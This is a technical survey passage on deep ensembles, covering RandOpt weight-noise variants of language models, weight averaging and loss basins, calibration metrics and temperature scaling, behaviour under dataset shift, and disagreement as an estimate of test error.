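RandOpt uses the same noise scale throughout the network, although an equal change may matter much more in one layer than in another. Yoshihara and Hamade (2026), in *Modular Norm RandOpt*, adjust it for each weight matrix $p$. They draw Gaussian noise $Z_p$ and change the matrix by

$$\Delta\theta_p=\frac{R}{s_p}\,\frac{Z_p}{\lVert Z_p\rVert_p}.$$

The norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert_p$ depends on the matrix's role, and for an ordinary layer it is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch an input. $R$ sets the overall amount of noise, and $s_p$ reduces it where the network is more sensitive. Selection and voting stay the same.

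With this noise, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct needed a third as many variants to match RandOpt on Countdown, and at most a twelfth as many on GSM8K. Across seven tasks and three sizes of Qwen2.5, average accuracy was higher in 14 of 21 settings and equal in one. OLMo-3-7B-Instruct showed a slight gain on Countdown and a slight loss on GSM8K.

These experiments also suggest that selection can make little difference. On GSM8K, an ensemble of 25 unselected variants beat RandOpt's best 25 of 300. Choosing 25 from 3,000 instead of from 100 raised the new method's accuracy on GSM8K only from 74.2% to 74.5%, and its accuracy on Countdown stayed at 38.4%. The best single variant of 3,000 scored just 16.2% on Countdown, so most of the ensemble's accuracy there again came from voting.

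Yoshihara and Hamade also counted how many members answered each GSM8K question correctly. With ten-member ensembles, their method scored 2.6 points higher than RandOpt. A change in those counts, with fewer questions that no member could solve, accounted for 85% of the gain. The rest came from the vote succeeding more often at a given count. A change in the counts can reflect better members as well as more diverse ones, but the new noise produced far too few high-scoring variants to explain the smaller pool.

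### Averaged weights and shared basins

If the variants share a basin, averaging their weights should give a network about as good as a typical member. Dufour and colleagues tried this with OLMo on Countdown. The averaged network scored 68.4%, compared with 91.7% for the vote and 66.6% for the unmodified model. They read the result as evidence against a coherent basin of experts. However, the arithmetic of random noise predicts it without any barrier. For variants with the same noise scale,

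$$\sum_i\lambda_i\theta_i=\theta_0+\sigma\sum_i\lambda_i\varepsilon_i,$$

and the combined noise is again Gaussian, with a standard deviation of $\sigma\sqrt{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}$ for each weight. An equal average of 50 variants has only 14% of the original noise, so it is nearly the pretrained model and performs like it. Averaging 50 random output biases would likewise leave almost no bias.

The formula also suggests that the variants are jointly connected. Any weighted average of random variants is statistically equivalent to a random variant with less noise, so no barrier should appear on average if reducing the noise does no extra damage. This argument applies to unselected variants, but selection seems to change little, because the noise vectors of the best 50 were almost exactly perpendicular, like those of random variants. The vote's advantage on Countdown doesn't indicate a barrier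 either, since members gained only about 2 points over the original model and the averaged network gained 1.8.

This is an inference from closeness and accuracy, and measuring the loss along the line directly would give better evidence. Dufour and colleagues tested the point halfway between selected variants, using 20 pairs and 200 questions, and found 69.8% accuracy there and 69.7% at the ends. But they kept the norm of the average unchanged. If that means they scaled the averaged noise back to its original length, the network they tested was not on the straight line. For random pairs, it would then be equivalent to a new random variant, which has the same expected accuracy whether or not a barrier lies between the pair.

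Combining the variants differently can preserve much of the ensemble's gain in a single network. Zhang and colleagues give more weight to variants whose noise agrees with the rest, rescale the result to keep it from shrinking, and search again around the new weights. Their single network averaged 50.0%, closing 56% of the gap between the original models and the vote of 50 variants. Gan and Isola trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on the ensemble's written solutions and reached 74.9% on GSM8K, compared with 76.4% for the ensemble and 58.8% for the original.

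The frozen model is the hardest case to reconcile with the claim that diversity requires different basins. One could count an output bias as an extra weight, but ordinary sampling changes no weights, and voting over the sampled answers still brought large gains. Answers can therefore differ in useful ways while the model stays at one point in the loss landscape.

These differences may not be the kind that deep ensembles provide, however. Samples from one model all come from the same token probabilities, so they share whatever the model has failed to learn. Dufour and colleagues prove that, without selection, a vote of $K$ members returns the most likely answer with probability at least

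$$1-(A-1)e^{-K\gamma^2/2},$$

where $A$ is the number of possible answers and $\gamma$ is the most likely answer's lead over the next. With two possible answers, a lead of 0.4 and 50 members, that is 98%, whether the answer is right or wrong. A model with different pretraining might favour another answer. Neither Gan and Isola nor Dufour and colleagues compared their ensembles with separately pretrained models, so their results cannot tell us how much more diversity other basins would add.

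## Calibration and uncertainty estimates

People use deep ensembles for their probabilities as well as their accuracy. A doctor may order another test when a diagnosis comes with 60% confidence and skip it at 99%, so those percentages need to be reliable. Researchers often credit separate basins for good probabilities too, as Gillis and Trappenberg do in their survey. Predictive diversity changes an ensemble's confidence, but it can make the probabilities better or worse.

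### Measures of calibration

A network's confidence is the highest probability it gives to any class. The network is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that predictions made with 60% confidence are right 60% of the time. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts $N$ test predictions into bins $B_1,\dots,B_K$ by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

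$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{b=1}^{K}\frac{|B_b|}{N}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_b)-\mathrm{conf}(B_b)\big|.$$

Suppose half the predictions have 90% confidence and are right 80% of the time, while the other half have 60% confidence and are right 60% of the time. The ECE is then 5 percentage points.

A low ECE does not make a classifier useful. *Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?* (Wu and Gales, 2021) points out that a system that always outputs the overall class frequencies is perfectly calibrated. On CIFAR-100, such a system gives each class a probability of 1% and is right 1% of the time. The ECE also depends on the choice of bins and is computed only from the top predicted class.

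Two other measures reward accuracy and calibration together. The negative log-likelihood is the cross-entropy loss averaged over the test set. The Brier score is the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer:

$$\mathrm{Brier}=\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{c}\big(p(c\mid x_n)-\mathbf 1[y_n=c]\big)^2.$$

The Brier score is lowest on average when the predicted probabilities are the true ones. Because it is a squared error, the ambiguity decomposition applies to it. The ensemble's score equals the members' mean score minus the variance of their probabilities, summed over the classes. If the members' mean score stays the same, greater diversity, measured by this variance, therefore always improves the ensemble's Brier score, but it is not guaranteed to improve the expected calibration error (ECE).

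### How averaging changes confidence

Suppose two networks each assign 80% probability to the class they predict on every input of a two-class problem. Each is right 80% of the time, so both are calibrated. If their errors are independent, they disagree on 32% of inputs. On those inputs, their average prediction is 50% for each class, and a random choice is right half the time. On the other 68%, the average is still 80%, but the networks are right 94% of the time because they are seldom both wrong. The ensemble is therefore underconfident, with an ECE of 9.6 points.

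If the networks make the same choices as before but with 95% confidence, each is badly overconfident, with an ECE of 15 points. Where they agree, their 95% confidence almost matches their 94% accuracy, and the ensemble's ECE is only 0.6 points. The same disagreement that worsened the ensemble's calibration when its members were well calibrated improves it when they are overconfident.

For any such pair with accuracy $a$, confidence $c$ and disagreement rate $d$, the ensemble's average confidence exceeds its accuracy by

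$$(c-a)-\big(c-\tfrac12\big)d.$$

The first term is the members' overconfidence, and the second is the amount that disagreement removes. If the two pairs disagreed on only 16% of inputs, the overconfident pair would remain 7.8 points overconfident, while the calibrated pair would be only 4.8 points underconfident. An ensemble with less diversity, such as one confined to a single basin, can therefore be better or worse calibrated than a deep ensemble, depending on how overconfident its members are.

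Rahaman and Thiery (2020), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles*, derive a more general result for two classes. Let $p$ be the predicted probability of the first class, and let $Y$ be 1 if that class is correct and 0 otherwise. They define the deviation from calibration as

$$\mathrm{DC}(p)=\mathbb E\big[(Y-p)^2-p(1-p)\big],$$

which is zero for a calibrated network, and tends to be positive for an overconfident one and negative for an underconfident one. For an equal average of $M$ members, their formula becomes

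$$\mathrm{DC}(\bar p)=\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}\mathrm{DC}(p_m)-2\,\mathbb E[V],$$

where $V$ is the variance of the members' probabilities. Calibrated members thus produce an uncalibrated ensemble as soon as any two of them differ.

Wu and Gales reach a similar conclusion for any number of classes. An ensemble's confidence is the top probability in the average of its members' predictions, and it cannot exceed the members' average confidence. If the members are calibrated, their average confidence equals their average accuracy. An ensemble that is more accurate than its members are on average must then be underconfident by at least that difference in accuracy.

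### Calibrating the ensemble as a whole

The standard way to correct miscalibration is temperature scaling, which divides a trained network's class scores by a temperature chosen to minimize cross-entropy on held-out data. A temperature above 1 lowers confidence, and one below 1 raises it. With an ensemble, one can scale each member before averaging or scale the whole ensemble once. Rahaman and Thiery compared the two methods on CIFAR-100.

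| Predictor | Accuracy | ECE (points) | Negative log-likelihood | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single networks | 70.8% | 9.8 | 1.17 | 0.411 |
| Their ensemble | 78.4% | 5.9 | 0.782 | 0.308 |
| Single networks, each calibrated | 70.8% | 2.1 | 1.07 | 0.396 |
| Ensemble of the calibrated networks | 78.4% | 13.2 | 0.859 | 0.331 |
| Ensemble calibrated after averaging | 78.4% | 3.4 | 0.770 | 0.303 |

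Calibrating the networks before averaging their predictions more than doubled the ensemble's calibration error. Averaging first and then fitting one temperature gave the best scores on all three measures of the ensemble's probabilities. Rahaman and Thiery suggest that ensembles got their reputation for good calibration because early studies used mildly overconfident networks, and averaging corrects mild overconfidence.

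Many current training recipes produce less confident networks. Mixup, for example, trains on blends of two images and their labels. When Rahaman and Thiery trained networks this way on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, the ECE rose from 7.3 points for one network to 12.4 for four and 13.9 for fifteen, while the Brier score improved from 0.464 to 0.432. The larger ensembles' predictions were better but underconfident.

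Sampling around a single network has the same effect. With mixup on the full CIFAR-100 dataset, averaging twenty samples raised the ECE from 3.3 to 5.5 points for SWAG and from 4.9 to 9.1 for dropout. The samples evidently differed enough to lower confidence without separate training runs. This fits the underconfidence that Jordahn and colleagues suspected in large ensembles with local sampling.

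In November 2025, Fredsgaard and Schmidt ran a broader test of whether to tune an ensemble as a whole. They used four networks for CIFAR-10 and a set of molecular graphs, and eight for tabular forest data and news articles. The next table gives the ECE, in points, when they held out 5% of the training data to fit the temperatures.

| Task | No scaling | Each member scaled | One temperature for the ensemble |
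|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.9 | 1.3 | 0.5 |
| Molecular graphs | 2.8 | 4.8 | 3.9 |
| Forest data | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| News articles | 2.1 | 4.2 | 2.1 |

A shared temperature was never worse than separate ones. Compared with no scaling, it gave a clear improvement only on CIFAR-10 and a very small one on the forest data. Both kinds of scaling made results worse on the molecular graphs. That task has only 3,288 training graphs, so the 5% used to estimate the temperature is about 164 graphs, which may be too few for a reliable estimate.

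Fredsgaard and Schmidt also compared two rules for stopping training. The first stops each member when its own validation loss stops falling, and the second stops all members when the ensemble's loss stops falling. The second rule trained the networks for longer and generally gave individual members a higher loss and worse calibration, but it lowered the ensemble's loss and error on all four tasks. Diversity fell on the forest data, rose on the news articles and hardly changed on the other two tasks, so greater diversity cannot explain the improvement in general. The simplest explanation is that longer training makes members more accurate and more overconfident, and averaging then removes much of the overconfidence.

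Reducing weight decay, a penalty on large weights, led to the same trade-off. On three of the four tasks, the ensemble did best with a weaker penalty than a single network did. On CIFAR-10 the weaker penalty cut the ensemble's ECE from 0.9 to 0.6 points and left its error about the same. On the forest data it reduced the error from 3.31% to 3.16% but raised the ECE from 0.1 to 0.4 points.

### Diversity under dataset shift

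Calibration matters most when the inputs no longer resemble the training data. The claim that deep ensembles cope well with such shifts goes back mainly to Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues (2019), who found in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* that ensembles kept their accuracy and calibration better than the other methods they compared. The usual explanation is that the training data don't force members to agree on unfamiliar inputs, so their predictions spread out and the average becomes less confident. The greater divergence that Fort and colleagues measured on corrupted images seems to fit this explanation.

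Ensembling does not always improve calibration. Rahaman and Thiery trained networks with mixup on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and tested them on images with added noise. Single networks had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 6.6 points, while their ensemble had an ECE of 15.1. Fitting a temperature after averaging the predictions reduced the ensemble's ECE to 1.7.

Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, tested the explanation itself. They measured the uncertainty of a prediction by $U(p)=1-\sum_c p(c)^2$, which is 0 when one class has all the probability and grows as the probability spreads out. An ensemble's uncertainty then splits exactly into two parts:

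$$U(\bar p)=\underbrace{\sum_c \mathrm{Var}_m\big[p_m(c)\big]}_{\text{diversity}}+\underbrace{\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}U(p_m)}_{\text{average uncertainty of the members}}.$$

If two members assign probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6 to the first of two classes, their diversity is 0.045 and their average uncertainty is 0.33, for a total of 0.375.

If diversity helped identify unfamiliar inputs beyond what the members' individual uncertainty shows, it should be higher on unfamiliar inputs than on familiar ones where the members are equally uncertain. Abe and colleagues tested this with ten ensembles trained on CIFAR-10 and three trained on ImageNet. The shifted test sets included CINIC10, which has the same classes as CIFAR-10 but takes its images from ImageNet, and ImageNetV2, a new set of images collected in the same way as ImageNet's.

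Diversity was higher on the shifted images, but the difference almost vanished when shifted and unshifted images were matched for the members' average uncertainty. The remaining difference was usually a few percent or statistically insignificant, with scattered exceptions on artificially corrupted images. Measuring diversity by the Jensen-Shannon divergence gave the same result. Shifted test sets contain more images that make each network unsure, and networks disagree more on such images whether or not they are shifted.

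An exact Bayesian method behaves differently. Abe and colleagues fitted a Gaussian process, a model whose posterior can be computed exactly, to 25 points on one side of a line. Its posterior variance was much higher on the other side, where it had no data, even at equal levels of noise. They therefore advise against treating an ensemble's diversity as a measure of uncertainty due to a lack of data.

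Their test shows that diversity carries little information about shift beyond the members' own uncertainty. Diversity still contributes to the ensemble's probabilities. By the identity above, an ensemble without it would be more confident on shifted images, and its Brier score would be worse by exactly the missing variance.

### Larger single networks

Abe and colleagues then tested whether one larger network could provide the same benefits. They compared an ensemble of four ResNet18 networks with a single wider network of about equal accuracy (94.3% on CIFAR-10). Both had a Brier score of 0.084 on CIFAR-10 and 0.210 on CIFAR10.1, a newer test set on which classifiers do worse.

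The ensemble and the larger network improved on a single ResNet18 on much the same images. Across images, their improvements had a correlation of 0.81 on CIFAR-10 and 0.76 on CIFAR10.1, which is about what one would find between two equally good ensembles or two equally good single networks. High diversity on an image thus mostly indicates that a better network would do better on it.

To test robustness, Abe and colleagues used the fact that, across many networks, performance on the original test set predicts performance on a shifted one, usually along a nearly straight line. A method is effectively robust if it lies above this line, meaning it loses less performance than its original score would suggest. Ensembles fell on the same line as single networks for accuracy, negative log-likelihood and Brier score, so they were not effectively robust. This was also true of ensembles that mixed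 different architectures, whose members should be more diverse.

The evidence is weaker for calibration alone. The ECE on the original test set hardly predicted the ECE on a shifted one, so there was no trend to compare ensembles against, and on CIFAR10.1 ensembles had some advantage. A related measure, which squares the gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin, gave a clear linear trend for CIFAR-10 and CINIC10. On ImageNet, however, a linear trend explained only about 11% of the variation, so finding that ensembles do no better than expected means little there.

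A single network occupies one point in the loss landscape, so if it can match an ensemble's accuracy, robustness and uncertainty estimates, those benefits don't require members in separate basins. Separate basins might still be a convenient way to get them. Abe and colleagues regard ensembling as a reliable way to improve a network, and note that training one network to match an ensemble isn't always easy.

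A linear model whose minima form a straight valley shows how an ensemble can make the same predictions as a single model. Each trained member's weights are the sum of a part fixed by the data and a part left over from its starting weights. If the starting weights average to zero, the leftover parts cancel in a very large ensemble, which then predicts exactly what a single model started from zero would predict. This holds however diverse the members are, and their variance measures only how far they are from that single model.

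Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2024), in *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, study networks with random, fixed first layers and more weights than they need to fit the data. They prove that, without weight decay, an infinite ensemble of such networks makes the same predictions as one infinitely wide network. With small weight decay, the predictions are nearly the same. A finite ensemble comes close to a single network with the same total number of weights. The variance among members then reflects the expected effect of adding capacity, much as Abe and colleagues found in trained networks. Members of real deep ensembles learn their features, so the theorem doesn't cover them directly.

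### Training members to disagree

*Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles* (2023), also from Abe's group, found that rewarding diversity during training can harm ensembles of large networks. This suggests that diversity is not in itself what makes ensembles work. According to Lion and colleagues' summary of the finding, the reward pushes predictions apart whether or not they are correct, so it can damage the individual members.

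Accurate networks are especially vulnerable because a high average probability leaves little room for variance. If the members' probabilities of the correct class average $\bar p$, their variance is at most $\bar p(1-\bar p)$, so a standard deviation of 0.2 requires an average no higher than 0.958. Large networks are right and nearly certain about most images, so on those images they can become more diverse only by becoming less sure of the right answer.

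Another approach is to train all the members together on the loss of their average. *Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion* (Jeffares, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reports that this fails because members can increase their diversity in ways that do not improve generalisation. In a regression problem, for example, one member can add 0.2 to all its predictions while another subtracts 0.2 from its own. Their average is unchanged, while the ambiguity and the members' mean error rise by the same amount.

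Diversity can also be high for reasons that have little to do with accuracy. Fredsgaard and Schmidt tested BatchEnsemble with different starting values for the factors by which each member rescales the shared weights. When these factors started close to 1, the four members had a Jensen-Shannon divergence of only 0.007, similar to other tests of the method in which the members were nearly identical. When each factor started randomly at +1 or −1, the divergence rose to 0.106, more than the 0.086 of four independent networks. Yet this BatchEnsemble had a higher error than the independent networks (7.9% against 6.7%) and a higher ECE (2.0 points against 1.4).

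Random signs probably also put the members in separate basins. At the start of training, two members have opposite signs on about half of their weights, so those weights cancel at the midpoint between the members. But Fredsgaard and Schmidt did not measure the loss barriers between members. If the members were in separate basins, they still did not match a deep ensemble, despite their high diversity.

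### Disagreement as an estimate of test error

Calibration also links diversity to accuracy more directly. Let $v_k(x)$ be the share of all possible training runs that choose class $k$ for input $x$. Two independent runs disagree with probability

$$1-\mathbb E\Big[\sum_k v_k(x)^2\Big],$$

and a single run is wrong with probability $1-\mathbb E[v_y(x)]$, where $y$ is the correct class. Now suppose that the votes are calibrated, meaning that a class chosen by a share $v$ of the runs is correct with probability $v$. Then $\mathbb E[v_y(x)]=\mathbb E[\sum_k v_k(x)^2]$, and the disagreement rate equals the test error. One could then estimate the error of a network without any labels, by training it twice and counting disagreements.

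Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2022) proved in *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement* that if an ensemble of independently trained networks is well calibrated, the expected rate at which two of them disagree equals their expected test error. They found that the two rates were close in practice, even when both runs had the same starting weights and differed only in the order of the examples. This fits the measurements of Summers and Dinneen, whose networks disagreed about as often when only the order varied as when everything did. However, runs that share a random start usually end up in different basins, separated by a barrier.

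Kirsch and Gal (2022) object that the result is hard to use because the equality depends on calibration, and checking calibration on a new dataset requires labels. They also found that an ensemble's calibration can get worse as disagreement rises, which is when an error estimate would be most useful.

The equality, which means a disagreement-error ratio of exactly 1, provides another way to compare ensembles inside and outside a basin. A lower ratio means that networks agree with one another more often than they are right, so their votes are overconfident. In the CIFAR-100 experiments of Sadrtdinov and colleagues, the ratio was 0.66 for networks fine-tuned from one pretrained checkpoint and 0.80 for networks from separate checkpoints. They divided by the higher of two error rates, so the true ratios are slightly higher. The average member erred on 14.0% of images in both cases, but estimating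 error from disagreement would have given about 9.3% inside the basin and 11.2% across checkpoints.

Votes from within the basin were therefore more overconfident, as expected if its members share errors. The shared errors could come from the common pretraining instead of the basin, and StarSSE, which searches the same basin more widely, raised the ratio. These figures measure the calibration of votes, and averaged probabilities can behave differently.

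### Calibration inside one basin

Lion and colleagues made the most careful comparison of single-basin and ordinary ensembles. They report accuracy, cross-entropy and robustness to corrupted images, but no ECE or Brier scores, so their results don't settle how the two compare on calibration.

The accuracy figures allow a rough prediction of calibration. If the members had been calibrated on CIFAR-100, each ensemble would have been underconfident by at least its ensemble gain, which was 4.7 points for the deep ensemble and 2.4 for the branches in one basin. If the members had been overconfident, the deep ensemble's greater diversity would have corrected more of the overconfidence. One cannot tell which ensemble had the better ECE without knowing the members' calibration.

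Other comparisons give mixed results, and none isolates the effect of the basin. Singular value ensembles had a smaller calibration gap on film reviews than separately fine-tuned networks, but it is unclear whether the members of either shared a basin. Quint's ensembles, built around one trained network, recognised unfamiliar images slightly better than a deep ensemble did. Even Gillis and Trappenberg give top ratings for recognising unfamiliar inputs to some single-network methods that measure how far an input lies from the training data.

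A fair test would compare the negative log-likelihood and Brier scores of Lion and colleagues' branched and ordinary ensembles after fitting one temperature to each ensemble's averaged predictions. The temperature would remove most of the general over- or underconfidence, which depends more on the training recipe than on basins. The members would also need to be equally accurate, since more accurate members improve both scores on their own.
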